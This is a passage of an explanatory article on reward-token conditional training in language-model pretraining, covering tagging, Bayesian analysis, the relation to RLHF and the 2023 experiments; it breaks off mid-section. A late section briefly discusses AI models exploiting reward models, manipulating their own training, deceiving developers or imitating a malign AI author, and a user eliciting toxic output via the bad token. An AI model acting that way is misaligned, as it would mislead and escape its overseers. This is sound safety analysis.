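# Reward-token conditional training in language-model pretraining

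## What reward-token training is and how it is done

Reward-token conditional training steers what a language model writes by labelling its training text. A scoring program rates each sentence, and a label for the rating goes in front of the sentence. The model then trains on the labelled text as it would on any other text. To get good writing from the trained model, a user starts the text with the label for the best rating, and the model continues from there. The central study of the method is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which used models of 124 million parameters.

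A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and for any sequence of tokens it gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

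Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ is its parameters, $x_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $x_{<j}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, adjusts $\theta$ to make this sum as large as possible over billions of tokens of text. Papers abbreviate this objective as MLE, for maximum-likelihood estimation. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

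A language model that has learned to predict internet text produces text that resembles it. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, traces a class of failures to this fact. Internet text contains insults, private details about living people and false claims, and the pretraining objective gives as much credit for predicting these as for predicting anything else. A model can therefore write insults even when its training has worked correctly.

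Developers usually correct a language model's faults after pretraining by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller amount of material, often with the help of a reward model. A reward model is any scorer that takes a piece of text and returns a number for how well the text meets some preference. It may be a neural network trained on human judgements or a set of hand-written rules. Korbak and colleagues used this scoring during pretraining instead, and called the approach pretraining with human feedback (PHF). Conditional training is one of several PHF objectives they tried.

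### Why keep undesirable text at all

Korbak and colleagues argue against deleting all undesirable text from the training data. They say that this makes the model considerably less capable, citing work by Welbl and colleagues, and that high-quality text is already scarce. They also point to evidence that training on less diverse data makes models less robust and can amplify social biases.

A document with one vicious sentence may still contain forty useful ones, and a model can learn even from the vicious sentence, which uses ordinary grammar and refers to real things. Developers label such sentences so that the model can learn from them without writing them unasked. During training, the model still has to predict the vicious sentence, but it does so alongside a tag that will be absent when someone uses the model.

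The paper's companion post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, puts this in more technical terms, suggesting that training with tags decouples the learning of representations (the model's internal encodings of text) from generation. Commenters guessed that if the model really does need the bad sentences, replacing them with junk should damage its good text too, but they offered no experiment.

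### Where the idea comes from

The practice of placing a label before text to control its character predates its use for human preferences. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text in which every sequence began with a control code naming its source. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the horror code and a satisfied customer's account under the reviews code. Users could add a star rating to the reviews code, which is very close to a reward token because a rating is a score that somebody gave. Most of the codes, however, came from existing structure in the data, such as the website a text was taken from. Reward-token training also draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards. The decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is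 a sequence model trained on records of rewards, situations and actions, both good and bad. When used, it is given a high desired return, meaning the sum of rewards to come, and produces actions that would go with it. Korbak and colleagues describe their own method as analogous, with sentences replacing actions and a good token replacing the high return.

### Scoring and tagging

The procedure first splits every document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A document is then a sequence $x = (x^1, \ldots, x^{|x|})$, where $x^i$ is the $i$-th segment, and the reward model gives each segment a score $R(x^i)$. Korbak and colleagues found that labeling short segments worked substantially better than giving a whole document one label.

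"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" tested the method on three preferences, each with its own scorer. The first was avoiding toxicity, scored by Detoxify, a neural classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. The reward was the negative of that probability. Detoxify was trained mainly on short online comments, which is a practical reason to give it single sentences. The second preference was avoiding personal data, which was detected by Scrubadub. It uses pattern matching to find items such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and a small language-processing model to find names of people, places and organisations. The third preference was that Python code should follow PEP8, the language's official style guide, and the program pycodestyle counted the violations.

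| Preference | Segment | Reward $R$ | Condition for the good token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | sentence | minus the probability of toxicity | probability of toxicity at most 0.00056 |
| Avoid personal data | sentence | minus the number of detected items per character | no item detected |
| Follow PEP8 | line of code | minus the number of violations per character | no violation detected |

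These scorers are cruder than the phrase "human preferences" suggests. Scrubadub's rules count a mention of Paris against a sentence because it is a place name, just as they count a leaked address. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a problem with scoring code line by line, which is that whether a line violates PEP8 can depend on the lines before it. For instance, PEP8 calls for two blank lines before a function, and a checker reports the missing lines at the function.

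A segment then gets the good token in front of it if its score $R(x^i)$ is at least a threshold $t$, and the bad token otherwise. Both are special tokens added to the vocabulary, and they never occur in ordinary text.

For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues list a threshold of $5.6 \cdot 10^{-4}$. This makes sense as a probability of toxicity but not as a reward. The reward is minus that probability, so it never rises above zero, and the rule above would label every sentence bad. The same positive value, 0.00056, appears in the settings of the released toxicity model on the *hungry_saha* page of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share trained models. Read as a probability, the threshold means that a sentence counts as good when the classifier gives it at most about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being toxic.

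The threshold for the good token is very strict. In a comment under the LessWrong post, Korbak recalled that only about the safest 5% of sentences received the good token and the rest received the bad one, though this was a rough figure from memory. He called the thresholds risk-averse. The great majority of sentences tagged bad in the toxicity runs are harmless. A sentence that the classifier gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic is clean for ordinary purposes, but it still gets the bad token. "Good" is therefore better read as "exceptionally safe" and "bad" as "everything else". Korbak added that models do tend to write toxic text when they start from the bad token, though not always.

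The other two preferences use a threshold of zero. Their reward is minus the number of faults the scorer detects, so zero is the highest possible reward, and every segment without a detected fault receives it. The share of text that gets the good token is therefore the share in which the scorer finds no faults, and the 5% figure does not apply. A developer cannot make the standard stricter by raising the threshold, because no segment scores above zero. The bad token means that the scorer found at least one fault by its own rules, but it does not distinguish a line with one stray space from a line with five violations.

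### A worked example

Take a document of four sentences. The toxicity scores below are invented, but the threshold is the real one.

| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Token |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery on Mill Street opens at seven. | 0.0003 | good |
| Its rye bread usually sells out by noon. | 0.0011 | bad |
| Only a complete idiot would turn up at one. | 0.9300 | bad |
| On Sundays the shop stays closed. | 0.0005 | good |

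With the special tokens in capitals, the training string is:

> GOOD The bakery on Mill Street opens at seven. BAD Its rye bread usually sells out by noon. BAD Only a complete idiot would turn up at one. GOOD On Sundays the shop stays closed.

The second sentence is as innocent as the first, but it counts as bad because its score of 0.0011 is above the threshold of 0.00056. A real document would probably have a much smaller share of good sentences than the two in four shown here. The insult stays in the text, so the model still trains on predicting it, and the next sentence shows the model that a clean sentence can follow an insult when the good token comes between them.

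Document filtering, the obvious alternative, averages the scores over a document and discards the whole document if the average exceeds a threshold, which Korbak and colleagues set at 0.00078 for toxicity. This text averages about 0.23, so filtering would have discarded all four sentences, three of them only because of the other one's high score.

### Training on the tagged text

The training itself needs no new machinery. Writing $c^i$ for the token in front of segment $x^i$, the objective for a document is the log probability of tokens and segments together:

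$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|})$$

Reward-token training applies the standard pretraining objective to text made slightly longer by the reward token. Ecosyste.ms' *pretraining-with-human-feedback* (2023), a copy of the notes that accompany the study's code, lists the same loss function for standard pretraining and conditional training; only the data settings differ. The reward model annotates the corpus once and is not used while the language model trains.

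The chain rule splits the objective into two kinds of terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\leq i}, x^{<i}) \Big]$$

The second term serves the intended purpose. It trains the model to predict a segment from the preceding text and the segment's own tag, so the model learns to distinguish sentences that follow a good token from those that follow a bad one. The first term trains the model to predict the tag before it has seen the segment. In the bakery text, after "sells out by noon", the model must estimate whether the next sentence will be good. In a document full of abuse, a bad tag is the sensible prediction because more abuse is likely to follow. A model trained this way will readily generate a bad token itself and continue with text to match, unless something prevents it during generation.

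Korbak and colleagues left out the token in front of a random 1% of sentences. They found that this slightly improved the model's capabilities, as measured by KL from GPT-3, and reduced alignment only negligibly. KL from GPT-3 estimates how far a model's probabilities are from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, using text samples that GPT-3 generated. Those samples contain no reward tokens. Korbak and colleagues conjecture that such text differs from the training data of a model trained only on tagged sentences, and that including a few untagged sentences reduces the mismatch.

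If that explanation is right, part of the gain may come from how the model is measured. Text that seems unfamiliar because it lacks tags gets a low probability even if the model has lost no ability to read or write. The explanation is a conjecture. The untagged sentences are also useful when the model has to write more than one sentence.

### Generating text

Korbak and colleagues generate text without a prompt by giving the model the end-of-text token followed by the good token, then sampling as usual. The end-of-text token separates documents in the training data, so it signals that a new one begins.

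For toxicity and personal data, they then block both reward tokens by setting their probabilities to zero at every generation step. This prevents the model from writing a bad token and following it with worse text, and it keeps good tokens out of the output. However, only the first sentence then has a tag directly before it. At the end of that sentence, unless the document stops there, the model has learned to expect another tag about 99% of the time. With both tags blocked, most of the remaining probability is on ending the document or continuing with an untagged sentence. Without the 1% of sentences left untagged in training, the model would have almost no experience of continuing a text without a tag at this point.

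For code, Korbak and colleagues blocked only the bad token. The model could still write a good token before each new line, as it had seen in training, and a clean-up step removed these tokens from the finished program. This probably helps because each line gets its own good token, which matters more when segments are as short as lines of code. For HumanEval, a test in which a model must write working functions, they instead put the good token at the start and blocked both tokens from then on.

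Anyone using a prompt must also choose whether to put the good token before or after it. In their adversarial tests, Korbak and colleagues put the token before the prompt and blocked the bad token in the model's response. The released settings on Hugging Face, for a fixed set of difficult prompts, put the good token after the prompt, immediately before the model's response. Putting the token after the prompt is closer to the training format, in which a tag describes the segment that follows it. The training data almost never contained a good token followed directly by text like a hostile prompt.

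Blocking protects against the model slipping into the bad mode on its own, but not against a person who wants that mode. One commenter on the LessWrong post worried that the pair of tokens acts as a switch that a user could set the wrong way. Another proposed deleting the bad token from the vocabulary and the parameters just before release, so that anyone who wanted it back would have to rediscover it. Deletion is easy and would remove the convenient way to elicit undesirable text, but what the model had learned from that text would remain in its other parameters.

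### From two bins to many

The method can use more than two labels. With $K$ bins, a developer picks $K-1$ cut-offs $t_1 < t_2 < \ldots < t_{K-1}$ and gives a segment the label $k$ when its score is at least $t_{k-1}$ and below $t_k$, with no lower limit for the first bin and no upper limit for the last. Training is otherwise unchanged, and generation starts from label $K$. The 2023 procedure is the case $K = 2$. The cut-offs can be fixed values or quantiles, which sort the samples into groups of equal size, as in the fine-tuning method Quark.

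Using more bins preserves more of the information in the scores. A tag that is good 5% of the time and bad 95% of the time carries about 0.29 bits of information, while twenty equally common labels carry about 4.3 bits. In both cases the top bin holds the best 5% of segments. The twenty labels also divide the remaining 95%, so a harmless sentence with a score of 0.0011 no longer shares a label with an insult at 0.93. However, each of the twenty labels has fewer examples to learn from, and small differences in score may be only noise in the scorer. When the threshold is zero, more bins cannot separate the clean segments, because they all have the same score.

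The labels can be ordinary text instead of special tokens. *Introspective X Training* (2026) scores documents for quality from 1 to 5 and puts one of five ordinary phrases in front of each, from "low" through "medium" to "high". The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, handles these phrases like any other text, so the vocabulary doesn't change. The phrases count in the loss during pretraining, as reward tokens do in the 2023 procedure. The paper also tries using a full written critique of the document as the label.

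One can also do without bins and write the score out as a number. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does this in fine-tuning, with a base model of 8 billion parameters. The reward becomes part of the prompt, and the loss covers only the tokens of the response:

$$-\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid q, r, y_{<j})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $r$ is the phrase that states the reward, and $y$ is the response, with $y_j$ its token at position $j$. The minus sign makes this a quantity to minimise. The model is trained to use the reward but not to predict it. When the model is in use, the input must include the same phrase with a high number filled in. A number keeps the order and spacing of the scores, unlike separate labels, but the model has to learn what the digits mean. With bins, the developer decides in advance which differences in score matter.

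A less closely related method, described in *Steerable by Design* (2026), replaces the single score with a set of features computed from the segment itself, and measures the benefit in terms of information. If $C$ is the preceding text, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ the signal, then conditioning on the signal reduces the lowest loss that any model can reach on the segment from $H(Y \mid C)$ to $H(Y \mid C, F)$, where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty. This reduction cannot exceed the information in the signal. For a good token given to one sentence in twenty, the limit is 0.29 bits per sentence on average, so attending to the tag can lower the training loss only slightly. The features in *Steerable by Design* are meant to make the reduction as large as possible. There are too many of them for a user to set by hand, as one would a good token, and during generation the model conditions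 on its own prediction of the next segment's features.

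## What probability theory predicts about conditioning on a good score

A model that fitted its tagged training text perfectly would reproduce the text's statistics, including how often each kind of sentence follows a good token. We can calculate that frequency using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given evidence, from how common that kind of sentence is and how often it gets the good token.

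### Reweighting ordinary text

Let $c$ be the context, meaning all the text so far, and $x$ a segment that might come next. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid \text{good}, c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\, p(\text{good} \mid x, c)}{p(\text{good} \mid c)}$$

The denominator is the share of all continuations of $c$ that get the good token. It is the same for every $x$, so $p(x \mid \text{good}, c)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)$ times $p(\text{good} \mid x, c)$. Conditioning on the good token therefore reweights the ordinary distribution of text in that context.

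The 2023 scorers always give the same sentence the same tag, so $p(\text{good} \mid x, c)$ is either 1 or 0 for a finished sentence. Groups of sentences have rates in between because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of toxic continuations and 6% of non-toxic ones get the good token. The table applies these invented rates to an ordinary context, where 2% of continuations are toxic, and to a hostile prompt, where 90% are.

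| | Ordinary context | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, before conditioning | 2% | 90% |
| Toxic and tagged good | 0.02% | 0.90% |
| Non-toxic and tagged good | 5.88% | 0.60% |
| All tagged good | 5.90% | 1.50% |
| Toxic share of those tagged good | 0.34% | 60% |

In both columns the good token divides the odds of toxicity by six, the ratio of the two tagging rates. In the ordinary context the odds were 2 to 98 and become 1 to 294. Under the hostile prompt they were 9 to 1 and become 1.5 to 1, so toxic text is still more likely than not. To reduce the chance of toxicity under the hostile prompt to 1%, the token would have to divide the odds by 891, which means the scorer could tag only about one toxic sentence in 15,000 as good.

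A language model writes one token at a time, and the same rule holds at each step:

$$p(x_j \mid x_{<j}, \text{good}, c) = p(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)\, \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x_{\leq j}, c)}{p(\text{good} \mid x_{<j}, c)}$$

Each candidate token gains or loses probability according to how it changes the chance that the finished sentence will score well. Suppose "idiot" ordinarily has a 20% chance of following "Only a complete", and writing it cuts the chance of a good score from 6% to 0.1%. Under the good token, the probability of "idiot" falls to about 0.3%.

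The rule covers only the segment directly after the tag. The tag is a function of the sentence, so it adds no information once the sentence is written. For an ideal model, a good token before the first sentence therefore affects the second sentence only through the words of the first. If every untagged sentence had an independent 2% chance of being toxic, a ten-sentence text would contain a toxic sentence 18% of the time without tags, 17% of the time with a good token on the first sentence alone, and 3.3% of the time with one on every sentence. The real effect of a single token is probably larger, because clean sentences tend to follow clean sentences. The 2023 procedure for toxicity supplies only that first token and then blocks the rest.

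### How much a tag adds to the context

A model trained without tags also adapts to the kind of text it is continuing, but it has to infer the kind from the context. *Steerable by Design* illustrates this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The untagged model's prediction for the next token $w$ is an average over the two sources, weighted by how likely each source is in the context $c$:

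$$p(w \mid c) = p(\text{Wikipedia} \mid c)\, p(w \mid \text{Wikipedia}, c) + p(\text{Reddit} \mid c)\, p(w \mid \text{Reddit}, c)$$

A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt raise the weight on Reddit as the source, which makes the output more like Reddit text. Whoever writes the prompt therefore controls the model's estimate of the source. If the model receives the source as an input, it does not have to estimate it, and its output no longer depends on the weights.

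This protection covers only what the label records, which is the score and not toxicity itself. Most sentences with good scores are non-toxic, but the scorer misses some toxic ones. Under the hostile prompt in the table, the good token means the model no longer has to infer whether the next sentence will score well, but it still has to infer from the context how likely a well-scoring sentence is to be toxic.

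A tag can teach a model during training only to the extent that it lowers the best achievable loss on the next segment $Y$ below what the context $C$ alone allows. For a signal $F$, this reduction is the conditional mutual information $I(Y; F \mid C)$. *Steerable by Design* proves that a model that ignores the signal cannot achieve an average loss on a segment below $H(Y \mid C)$, the uncertainty that remains given the context, so any lower average loss must come from using the signal.

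The scorer computes the reward token from the text, so the segment determines the tag, and $I(Y; F \mid C)$ equals $H(F \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the tag before the segment appears. In the ordinary context of the table, where 5.9% of continuations get the good token, this is 0.32 bits per sentence, or 0.016 bits per token in a sentence of twenty tokens. Under the hostile prompt it is 0.11 bits per sentence. In a long abusive thread where the bad token is 99.9% certain, it is only 0.011 bits, because the context already almost determines the tag. The training signal for using the tag is therefore weakest in the contexts where a developer would most want the tag to work.

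In the ordinary context, the tag reduces an ideal model's loss by 4.1 bits on each good sentence but only 0.09 bits on each bad one, so good sentences account for about three quarters of the total reduction even though they are rare. This suggests that a tag can steer well even though it barely lowers the average loss.

A developer can raise the mutual information by making the context less predictive. *Steerable by Design* does this by splicing segments from elsewhere into training documents, so that the preceding text predicts what follows less well and the signal predicts it relatively better. In the paper's comparison of models with about 400 million parameters, splicing raised the conditioned model's strongest steering effect by 12.2% without changing fluency. This result is consistent with the theory, although the comparison used training runs the researchers already had.

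The gain in prediction also disappears when the model chooses its own tag. A tag that the model predicts from the context contains nothing that was not in the context, so its mutual information with the next segment is zero. If an ideal model sampled a tag at its natural frequency and then wrote a sentence to match, the result would be ordinary, unsteered text:

$$\sum_{\text{tag}} p(\text{tag} \mid c)\, p(x \mid \text{tag}, c) = p(x \mid c)$$

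Steering requires a person or a program to set the tag to something other than what the model would have predicted.

### Filtering the same segments

Suppose a developer leaves every document intact but computes the training loss only on segments with a good score. The segments included in the loss after a context $c$ then follow exactly the distribution $p(x \mid \text{good}, c)$. The model has the same target as the tagged model under the good token, but it needs no tags.

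The two methods differ in how much text they learn from. Korbak and colleagues trained on 3.32 billion tokens. If about 5% of that text carries the good token, the filtered model has roughly 166 million tokens and would need twenty passes over them to train for as long. The tagged model also learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from the other 95%. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer the tagged model's target, so any advantage has to come from estimating that target better from finite data. Tagging may also have a drawback, since a small model uses part of its capacity on bad text that it will never have to write.

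Deleting the bad segments would differ from conditioning on a good score because it also changes the contexts of the segments that remain. The training data would no longer contain polite sentences that follow an insult, so the model would have no examples of recovering from one.

In the 2023 study, filtering works on whole documents instead of segments. In a comment under the LessWrong post, Korbak said that filtering kept the best-scoring 25% of documents, which the model went through about four times. Filtering thus targets fairly clean documents, while conditional training targets exceptionally clean sentences. The methods compared in the study therefore also differ in unit and strictness.

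### When it matches reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes text, a reward model trained on human judgements scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. If reward were the only goal, the best possible model would always write the single highest-scoring text. Korbak calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model, since nothing in the objective values variety. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model $p$:

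$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, p)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(x)$ is the reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Korbak shows that this objective is a disguised form of distance to a fixed target:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x) \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

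$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ add up to one. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. The optimum matches conditioning on the good token when $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ is proportional to $p(\text{good} \mid x)$. Korbak derives the case where $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is never positive, so that $\exp(r(x))$ can serve as a probability. His example is a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive.

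The 2023 study's toxicity reward does not meet this condition, because it is minus the probability of toxicity, without the logarithm. With $\beta = 1$, the insult from the bakery text, which scores 0.93, would keep a weight of $e^{-0.93}$, or 0.39, while a sentence with a score of 0 would keep a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning would therefore make the insult only somewhat rarer. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 cuts the insult's weight to about 0.0001. The harmless sentence with a score of 0.0011 still keeps 99% of its weight, because the exponential falls gradually as the score rises. Conditioning on the good token would rule that sentence out altogether, because its score is above the threshold.

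A reward of 0 for good text and $-1$ for bad text reproduces the step. Bad text has a weight of $e^{-1/\beta}$, which approaches 0 as $\beta$ does, and in the limit the optimum is the ordinary distribution restricted to good text. It does not collapse onto one sentence, because all good text earns the same reward.

The two training methods share a target but can produce different models. Reinforcement learning minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi^*)$, measured on text that the model writes, which penalises the model for producing text that is unlikely under the target. Conditional training fits existing text, so it minimises the divergence in the other direction and penalises the model for failing to cover text that is likely under the target. The difference disappears if the model can match the target exactly. For real models, Korbak cites work by Go and colleagues, who found that the two directions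 trade alignment against diversity differently. He also separates the result about the optimum from the claim that models trained with RLHF in practice are best understood as conditional models, a claim the mathematics does not establish.

### Where the target or the estimate goes wrong

Korbak distinguishes the choice of a target distribution from the work of approximating it, and conditional training can fail at either step.

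The target treats all text in the best bin alike. Sentences with toxicities of 0.0001 and 0.0005 both get the good token, so the model should produce them in proportion to their ordinary frequencies. More bins would separate them, unless both fell in the new top bin.

The target also includes the scorer's errors. In the table, 60% of the good continuations of the hostile prompt are toxic sentences that the scorer missed, and a model that fitted its data perfectly would produce them at the same rate. Scrubadub, which detects personal data, flags place names, so a model that fitted its tags perfectly would avoid mentioning Paris. Raising the threshold helps only while it removes a larger share of the toxic sentences than of the clean ones. Once the scorer rates all the remaining toxic sentences as perfectly safe, a stricter threshold removes only clean sentences and so raises the toxic share.

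The model must also estimate $p(x \mid \text{good}, c)$ from good segments that followed contexts like $c$, and some contexts have hardly any. Suppose 1,000 of a million sentences follow hostile text of the kind in the table. Those hostile contexts supply only fifteen good sentences, nine of them toxic, while the other 999,000 contexts supply almost 59,000. With so few examples, the model's behaviour after hostile text depends mostly on how it generalises from other contexts. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether the model will apply what the good token means in ordinary text, and do better than the rule predicts, or follow the hostile text and neglect the tag.

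Researchers in reinforcement learning have met the same problem with methods that, like the decision transformer, learn from records of past behaviour. *RvS* (2021) describes a common framework for many of them, in which the desired outcome can be, for example, the average reward over the remaining steps. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out what such a model learns in the ideal case. If $\mu(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded behaviour chose action $a$ in situation $s$, then conditioning on a total reward $R$ gives

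$$\mu_R(a \mid s) = \mu(a \mid s)\, \frac{f(R \mid s, a)}{f(R \mid s)}$$

where $f$ is the probability density of obtaining $R$. It is the rule for the good token with a number in place of the tag. The conditions under which this produces good decisions have a literature of their own, including *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), and two of them can be seen in the formula.

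One issue is coverage. If the records contain no case of reward $R$ from situation $s$, the formula's denominator is zero and it gives no answer. If they contain only a few, the estimate is poor. Coverage can fail even when every part of a good performance is on record. If one record has a good first half and a bad second half, and another has the reverse, no record shows the total that two good halves would earn. Tagging single sentences avoids this particular problem, because each sentence has its own score and the model can combine good sentences from documents that were poor overall.

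The other condition concerns luck. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 5. Every record with a reward of 10 comes from the first action, so a model conditioned on 10 always picks it and gets an average reward of 1. Tagged sentences also avoid this problem, because the model writes everything the scorer reads. The problem would return if the score depended on something the model does not write, such as a user's reply.

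### Whether a conditioned predictor is safer

Korbak and colleagues give several reasons to expect that, in more capable systems, conditional training will cause fewer serious failures than reinforcement learning. They present their wider conclusions as hypotheses. Their main reason is that conditional training does not push a model to maximise reward, so the model should be less prone to exploit flaws in the reward model. They compare conditional training to quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the top few percent of its options instead of choosing the best one, which may be extreme or pathological.

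Bayes' rule supports this argument and puts a number on it. Since $p(\text{good} \mid x, c)$ cannot exceed 1,

$$p(x \mid \text{good}, c) \leq \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(\text{good} \mid c)}$$

In the table's ordinary context, the good token can make a sentence at most 17 times as likely. If an odd sentence occurs once in a million continuations and the scorer rates it as perfect, the token would raise its frequency to 17 in a million. A model that maximised reward without a penalty could write it every time. The limit increases as good text becomes scarcer, reaching 67 times under the hostile prompt.

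However, the argument is weaker against reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When the reward is the log probability of a good score and $\beta$ is 1, this method has the same optimum as conditional training, so the bound holds for that optimum too. The bound still distinguishes conditional training from reinforcement learning with a small penalty or an unbounded reward, and from training that exploits the reward model and never reaches its optimum.

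A second argument is that in conditional training the model cannot influence its training data, because the scorer labels a fixed corpus. In RLHF, the model learns from text it wrote itself. Korbak and colleagues associate such feedback with the risk that a model shifts its own training distribution or even manipulates its own training. This difference holds whatever the optimum looks like, but it applies only within a single training run and would shrink if later corpora contained much text written by earlier models.

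They also argue that catastrophic outcomes have a very low probability under the distribution of internet text, despite its faults, and that a model anchored to this text should behave predictably. Korbak adds that staying close to human text is a useful constraint because nobody can be certain of having the right reward function. Korbak and colleagues limit the argument to prompts that are close to the pretraining distribution. Hostile prompts may fall outside it, and the hostile column of the table shows how much the outcome depends on context even when the prompt is familiar.

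Their remaining argument is that the objective is simple and short-sighted because it rewards only predicting the next token, which might make long-term goals such as deceiving developers less likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the related claim that simple prediction presents the easiest known version of the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a trained network to pursue its training objective. Neither claim is based on measurements, and a simple objective does not guarantee a simple network.

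*Conditioning Predictive Models* also raises the main objection, which is that an accurate predictor can still do harm if what it predicts is harmful. A very capable model might, for example, predict the output of a malign AI system. The paper proposes choosing the condition carefully so that the model predicts humans instead, and on balance it regards conditioning as the "safest known way" to obtain human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from predictive models.

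A good score is a questionable choice in this respect because it describes the text without specifying the author. Suppose that a model assigns a one in 10,000 chance that the next passage comes from a malign system that always gets the good token, and that human authors get it 6% of the time. Conditioning on the good token raises the chance of the malign author to about one in 600. If the prompt asks for something so far beyond human ability that the malign author's starting chance is 10%, conditioning raises it to 65%. These figures are invented, but by Bayes' rule, conditioning on the good token shifts probability towards the authors who satisfy the scorer most reliably. A toxicity scorer gives no protection against a dangerous author who writes politely.

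Another worry, from a commenter on the LessWrong post, is that a model that hasn't learned about toxicity can't recognize it and has trouble avoiding it. The commenter later added that this worry might rest on a misreading. Conditional training still teaches the model about toxicity, because the model has to predict toxic sentences after the bad token. But the worry does apply to predictions made under the good token. If asked how a heated argument is likely to continue, a model conditioned on the good token would underestimate the likelihood of insults.

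In practice, few developers would release a purely conditioned predictor. Korbak and colleagues expect conditional training to need more data than RLHF to produce a usable assistant, and they suggest using it to reduce the amount of RLHF needed afterward. The conditioned model then becomes the prior $p$ in the formulas above, and a second reward multiplies it by $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. During RLHF, the model again learns from its own text and can exploit flaws in the reward model. How far it moves from the conditioned predictor depends on $\beta$ and the length of training.

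## The 2023 pretraining comparison on toxicity, personal data and code style

An ideal model trained only on clean segments would produce the same text as an ideal tagged model given the good token, so experiments are needed to show whether tagging is worthwhile. Korbak and colleagues trained the same small network from scratch eighteen times, once for each combination of six objectives and three preferences. One objective was standard pretraining, and the other five used the reward scores.

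### Models, data and tuning

Every model had the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. According to scaling research by Hoffmann and colleagues, this amount of text makes the best use of computing power for a model of that size. The models for toxicity and personal data trained on 1.95 million documents sampled from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, and those for code style trained on 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. Detoxify scored the text for toxicity, Scrubadub for personal data and pycodestyle for code style.

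Detoxify has 124 million parameters, as many as the models trained on the text it labelled. Scoring a text takes one forward pass, and training on it takes roughly three times as much compute, so labelling the toxicity data must have added about a third to the compute for a single run. Korbak and colleagues nevertheless describe the overhead as low, because a scorer can be much smaller than the model in training. A developer who trains many models on one corpus can also reuse the labels.

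The researchers used the training loss to tune the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text used for each parameter update) separately for each objective and preference. Some objectives also have their own settings, such as the threshold for a good token, and for these the researchers picked the values that did best on the same two main measurements they then reported. This biases the comparison slightly in favor of all five scored objectives over standard pretraining, which has no such setting to pick.

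### The rival objectives

Document filtering is standard pretraining with a switch $s(x)$ for each document:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = s(x)\,\log \pi_\theta(x)$$

The switch is 1 for a document whose average reward is above the cut-off and 0 for any other document.

With filtering, the model never sees the bad documents, so it has less chance to learn to write them. All runs had the same token budget, so the filtered models went through the surviving documents more than once. The number of passes is uncertain, since the comments under the forum post by Korbak and colleagues put it at four, but their list of released models labels the filtering runs "median", which suggests half the documents and two passes.

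Unlikelihood training rewards the model for predicting good segments and penalises it for predicting bad ones. With $G$ for the segments that pass the threshold and $B$ for the rest, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i \in G} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i \in B} \sum_{j} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\leq i}_{<j})\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to push bad sentences out of the model's repertoire word by word. The trouble is that a bad sentence consists mostly of ordinary words. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9, the penalty term is $\log 0.1$, or about $-2.3$. At a probability of 0.01 it is only $-0.01$. In "Only a complete idiot would turn up at one", the model can predict "up" after "turn" with confidence and "idiot" hardly at all, so the objective comes down harder on "up".

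Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps the standard objective but gives each segment a weight $w_i$ that grows with its reward:

$$w_i = e^{R(x^i)/\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

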